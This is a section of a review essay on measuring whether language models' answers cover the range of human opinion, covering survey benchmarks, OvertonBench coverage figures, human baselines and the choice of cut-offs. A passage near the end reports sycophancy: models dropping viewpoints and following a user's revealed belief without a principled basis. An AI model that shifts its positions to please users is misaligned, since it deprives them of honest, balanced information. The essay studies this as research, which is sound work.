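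Wu and Bodhwani's review, which covers work available up to October 2026, shows how unevenly researchers have pursued the three aims. Of its 70 works, 29 had both a clear aim and a measured human reference. Some had more than one, which gave 38 combinations: 18 for matching a distribution, 16 for steering and only four for covering the range of views. All four coverage studies used a general population, so none asked which views particular countries or social groups consider reasonable. (The review had no second coder, so the exact counts could change with another reader.)

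### Comparisons with opinion surveys

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues built the OpinionQA test from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel, and Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA from surveys in many countries. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes both as widely used. Santurkar and colleagues found that the models' answers differed substantially from those of US demographic groups, according to Yang, Wenger and So in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026). Durmus and colleagues found a Western bias, and that asking a model to represent a particular population could produce harmful stereotypes, according to Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025).

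The models in those studies are long out of date, but steering a model towards a group remains difficult. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, adapted four small models to 13 US groups, defined by party, gender, education, income or marital status. They checked how often a model's preferred answer was the group's most common one. On questions where the groups' most common answers differed, the original models matched 29.1% of the time. Naming the group in the prompt raised this to only 30.2%, and the most effective kind of training raised it to 40.6%. The models already matched Democrats better than Republicans, and training roughly doubled the gap.

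This score depends only on a group's most common answer. If 55% of Democrats favour a policy, a model that always answers in favour when responding as a Democrat gets full marks, even though it never expresses the view of the other 45%. Zhao and colleagues therefore make no claim about the spread of opinion within a group.

*POW* (2025) instead measured steerability as the share of a political map whose positions a model would express. This share ranged from 1% for DeepSeek-r1 to 67% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. However, the measure does not compare a model's answers with the views people hold, so a model could score well by expressing combinations of economic and social views that hardly anyone holds.

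Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, tried to match the whole distribution of survey answers. They gave a model many invented profiles, then chose and weighted the profiles so that their combined answers matched people's answers to part of a survey. On other questions from 14 American Trends Panel surveys, the mean squared error averaged 0.014, or a typical error of roughly 12 percentage points in the share of people choosing an option. A model can therefore reproduce much of a population's range of views if someone fits the prompts to human answers, but this doesn't help a chatbot user who asks one plain question.

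The comparison also depends on how researchers collect the model's distribution. Meister and colleagues found that models are generally more accurate when they report a population's percentages directly than when researchers sample individual answers. A model might correctly state that the public is divided 55 to 45 and still take the same side in every sampled answer.

### Philosophers and physicists

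Experts are a useful comparison for questions that the public has rarely considered. In *Can Machines Philosophize?*, Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025) used an existing survey of more than 500 physicists and philosophers of science. The survey had 30 statements, most about scientific realism, the view that successful science describes the world as it really is. Fourteen lean towards realism, such as "Electrons exist", and eight lean against it, such as the claim that the imperceptible objects of physics are only useful fictions.

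Pizzochero and Dellaferrera had a language model impersonate each participant, based on the person's background and beliefs, and respond to the same statements. On average, the simulated views differed from the participants' by only a few per cent. The simulated views leaned slightly less towards realism and were significantly more coherent.

Similar averages are weak evidence of a similar range, since a divided group can have the same average as a neutral one. The greater coherence of model answers may be a sign of narrowness. A physicist might be sure that electrons exist but doubt that physics reveals the true nature of the world. A model that produces more coherent sets of beliefs would leave out such combinations.

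The study also supplied much of the variety, because every impersonation started from a real person's profile. It therefore tests steering and can't show how many positions on realism would appear if a researcher asked a dozen chatbots, without profiles, whether electrons exist.

### How many of people's views does an answer cover?

The most direct evidence on coverage comes from Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who recruited 1,208 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 15 political questions and 45 about values and everyday life. For each of three questions, each participant wrote an opinion of 75 to 300 characters, rated how well answers from eight models represented their perspective, and voted on at least ten opinions from other participants.

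The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. This avoids the problem of embeddings placing opposite opinions close together, because participants decided which opinions they shared. An answer covered a viewpoint if the group rated it at least 4 out of 5 on average.

An answer's coverage can look poor or fairly good depending on whether the score gives equal weight to each viewpoint or to each person. A question on gun control produced six viewpoints. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws, and about 5% held a mixed position that accepted both regulation and gun rights. An answer that represented only these two viewpoints would score 2/6, or 0.33, if all viewpoints counted equally, and 0.66 if each were weighted by its number of supporters.

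On average, the models covered 39% of the viewpoints, with individual models between 35% and 42%. Combining the best-rated answers from all eight raised coverage to 69%. If each model had covered a random 39% of viewpoints, independently of the others, the combined figure would have been about 98%. The models must therefore often miss the same viewpoints. This could be because the models share habits, or because some viewpoints are hard for any answer to satisfy. The second possibility again makes it difficult to choose a null model.

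The estimates for rare viewpoints are unreliable. About 60 people answered each question, and they formed nearly eight groups on average, so a typical group had about eight members. Probably about three people held the mixed position on gun control. A view that 1% of the population holds has only a 45% chance of appearing among 60 people, so a model that expressed it could get no credit.

The ranking also depended on the subject. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest coverage on the political questions, at 0.36, and DeepSeek V3 had the lowest, at 0.22. On the other 45 questions, DeepSeek V3 had the highest coverage, at 0.49, and o4-mini ranked second to last.

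Poole-Dayan and colleagues also tested whether a judge model could replace the human raters, and reported a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores. That test replaced the human ratings for one model at a time and kept them for the other seven, so most of each ranking was bound to match. The eight predicted scores in their paper have a rank correlation of only about 0.26 with the eight human scores. The judge gave its highest score to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the human raters had ranked seventh. Automated coverage scores need much more checking before anyone uses them to rank models.

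A judge model may struggle even to count the viewpoints in a text. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark built from online debates, found that models tend to overestimate the number. If a judge splits one of four positions into two when building the human reference, the score of a model that covers two of the four changes from 2/4 to 3/5 if it includes the split position, or to 2/5 if it doesn't.

Ratings of how represented people feel can also favour one-sided answers (see the first section). *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* changed the judge's instructions for this reason, so its scores are not comparable with the original ones.

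*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) tested whether answers include the opinions in a discussion, without asking anyone how represented they felt. The researchers split comments from about 1,200 Reddit threads into separate claims, then checked how many of the claims a model's answer covered. A peer reviewer objected that Reddit users are disproportionately male, and Mundada and colleagues agreed to describe their results as specific to the platform.

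Long answers have an advantage on any coverage measure because they have more room for different views, so comparisons between models should control for length. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) notes the same advantage on a similar score for political statements.

### How much would people cover?

Complete coverage is an unrealistic standard, because another group of people wouldn't achieve it either. Yang and colleagues therefore measured how much of one human sample's answers a second human sample of the same size covered, and used the result as the baseline for models. They tested five models on three creative tasks: new uses for everyday objects, lists of unrelated words, and Harry Potter fan fiction. A response counted as covered if at least one response in the other sample had a sufficiently similar embedding.

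| Task | Average coverage by a model | Coverage by other people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for objects | 35% | 89% |
| Unrelated words | 39% | 89% |
| Fan fiction | 47% | 89% |

The models were worst at covering unusual human responses, and several models combined still covered less than a single human sample did. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased coverage on the object task from 21% to 50%. It also increased the share of model responses that fell outside the human range from 3% to 8%.

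These models are small and the tasks are creative, so the results are weak evidence about how current chatbots answer contested questions. But the design would work well for such questions. A researcher could collect opinions on compulsory voting from two samples of 500 people, sort them by stance and main reason instead of by embedding, and count how many of the first sample's viewpoints appear in the second sample and how many appear in 500 model answers. OvertonBench has no such comparison, so readers can't tell from its 39% how much a well-informed person would cover in an answer of the same length.

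### Human answers that come from models

Any new sample of free-text answers may include some that participants copied from a chatbot, as Schaeffer and colleagues suspected had happened in their pilot study. The risk is greatest for the kind of data that a study of viewpoints needs, because online participants earn money for each task and can paste a question into a chatbot in seconds.

When human participants copy their answers from models, the models look more like people than they are. Suppose 55% of people are in favour and 45% against, every model answers "for", and 30% of participants paste in a model's answer. The "human" sample then appears 68.5% in favour, and the models' distance from it falls from 0.45 to 0.315. In general, if the copied answers have the same mix of stances as the models' own, the percentage by which the distance shrinks equals the percentage of participants who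 copied.

Surveys from before chatbots became common avoid the risk that participants used one to answer, but opinions may have changed since. In-person interviews also reduce this risk, but they are more expensive. Participants also have less reason to use a chatbot when they vote on short statements, as they did in OvertonBench, than when they have to write.

Models can also narrow a human reference by supplying the options people choose from. Zhang, Milli and colleagues created the Community Alignment dataset to record which model answers people prefer. Yang and colleagues report that Zhang, Milli and colleagues found substantial variation in people's preferences but relatively little in the answers on offer. Wu and Bodhwani point out that people can't choose a viewpoint that none of the candidate answers contains. Preferences collected from a very diverse group of people can therefore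 still leave out many of their opinions.

### Fringe and false views

Researchers also have to decide which human views a model ought to cover. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. Because either condition is enough, a popular falsehood could qualify. They allow further restrictions, such as safety rules, which someone also has to choose.

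The case for including unpopular views is that majorities can be wrong, and that a view can't gain support if nobody hears it. A measure that ignored every minority view would also give good scores to the homogenised answers it was meant to detect. The main argument against including them is false balance, where a reader who sees a fringe claim next to a well-supported one may conclude that informed people are evenly divided. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, although they note that models were poor at this at the time.

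The cut-off, meaning the smallest share of people who must hold a view for it to count, can matter more than any difference between models. Suppose people hold five views, with shares of 60%, 25%, 10%, 4% and 1%, and a model expresses the two most common. The model covers two of three views if the cut-off is 5%, but two of five if it is 1%.

| Rule for the human views | Model's coverage |
|---|---|
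| All five count equally | 40% |
| Only views held by at least 5% count | 67% |
| Only views held by at least 20% count | 100% |
| Every view counts in proportion to its supporters | 85% |

A reviewer of Mundada and colleagues' paper objected that its main measure gave an opinion found in a handful of comments nearly the same weight as a very popular one. Equal weights suit an audit of omissions, while proportional weights are better for studying how many people would find their own view in an answer. Researchers should choose the cut-off before seeing the results and show how the ranking changes with other cut-offs.

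False views are easier to handle if the researcher separates stances from reasons. Opposition to compulsory voting is a legitimate position, but "it lowers turnout" is a poor reason for it, because election records contradict the claim. A model should not lose credit for leaving out the false reason if it gives the better arguments on the same side. I would keep such reasons in the human data, mark them as false, and calculate coverage without them. Dropping everyone who gave one would make opposition look rarer than it is.

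### One balanced answer for everyone

If every model replied to a contested question with the same balanced summary, a count of stances would show complete homogenisation. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) argues for a more favourable reading. It compared models before and after alignment, the training that makes them helpful and safe. Answers seemed to become less diverse, but most of the apparent loss came from the removal of irrelevant or unhelpful text and from longer answers that combined points previously spread over several. Someone who asks only once is better off with the combined answer, because they would otherwise have seen just one of the separate answers.

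The drawback is that everyone then gets the same arguments, with the same gaps. For example, ten models might answer a question that has six reasonable viewpoints.

| How the models answer | Viewpoints each reader sees | Viewpoints that appear anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| All give the same summary of four viewpoints | 4 | 4 |
| Each gives one viewpoint at random | 1 | About 5 |
| Each summarises four viewpoints, chosen at random | 4 | Nearly always 6 |

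The identical summaries serve each reader much better than the single opinions, but they all omit the same two viewpoints. The last row shows that balanced answers can avoid this if the models differ in which viewpoints they include. A study should therefore report the average coverage of a single answer and the coverage of all the models together, and list the viewpoints that no model expresses.

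Readers may not see an answer as less slanted because it includes many views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared coverage with separate ratings of political slant and found that models with broader coverage tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. They suggest that a model can seem neutral by giving a generic answer that leaves out minority views. But the comparison included only seven models, so the true correlation could easily be zero or positive.

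Answers can also become less balanced during a conversation. Mundada and colleagues found that answers covered fewer of the crowd's opinions once the user had revealed a belief. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that a pluralistic model should keep disagreement visible at that point and change its position only when given a good reason. In their small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to follow the user and scored poorly on whether they had a principled basis for changing position.

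A request for a decision can have the same effect. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that models gave balanced answers to direct questions and could argue either side of a debate, but often took definite positions when asked to judge one. Models in the medical study likewise mentioned the values on both sides, then repeatedly recommended the same option. A researcher who collects only summaries of a debate will find balanced answers but miss these shared conclusions.
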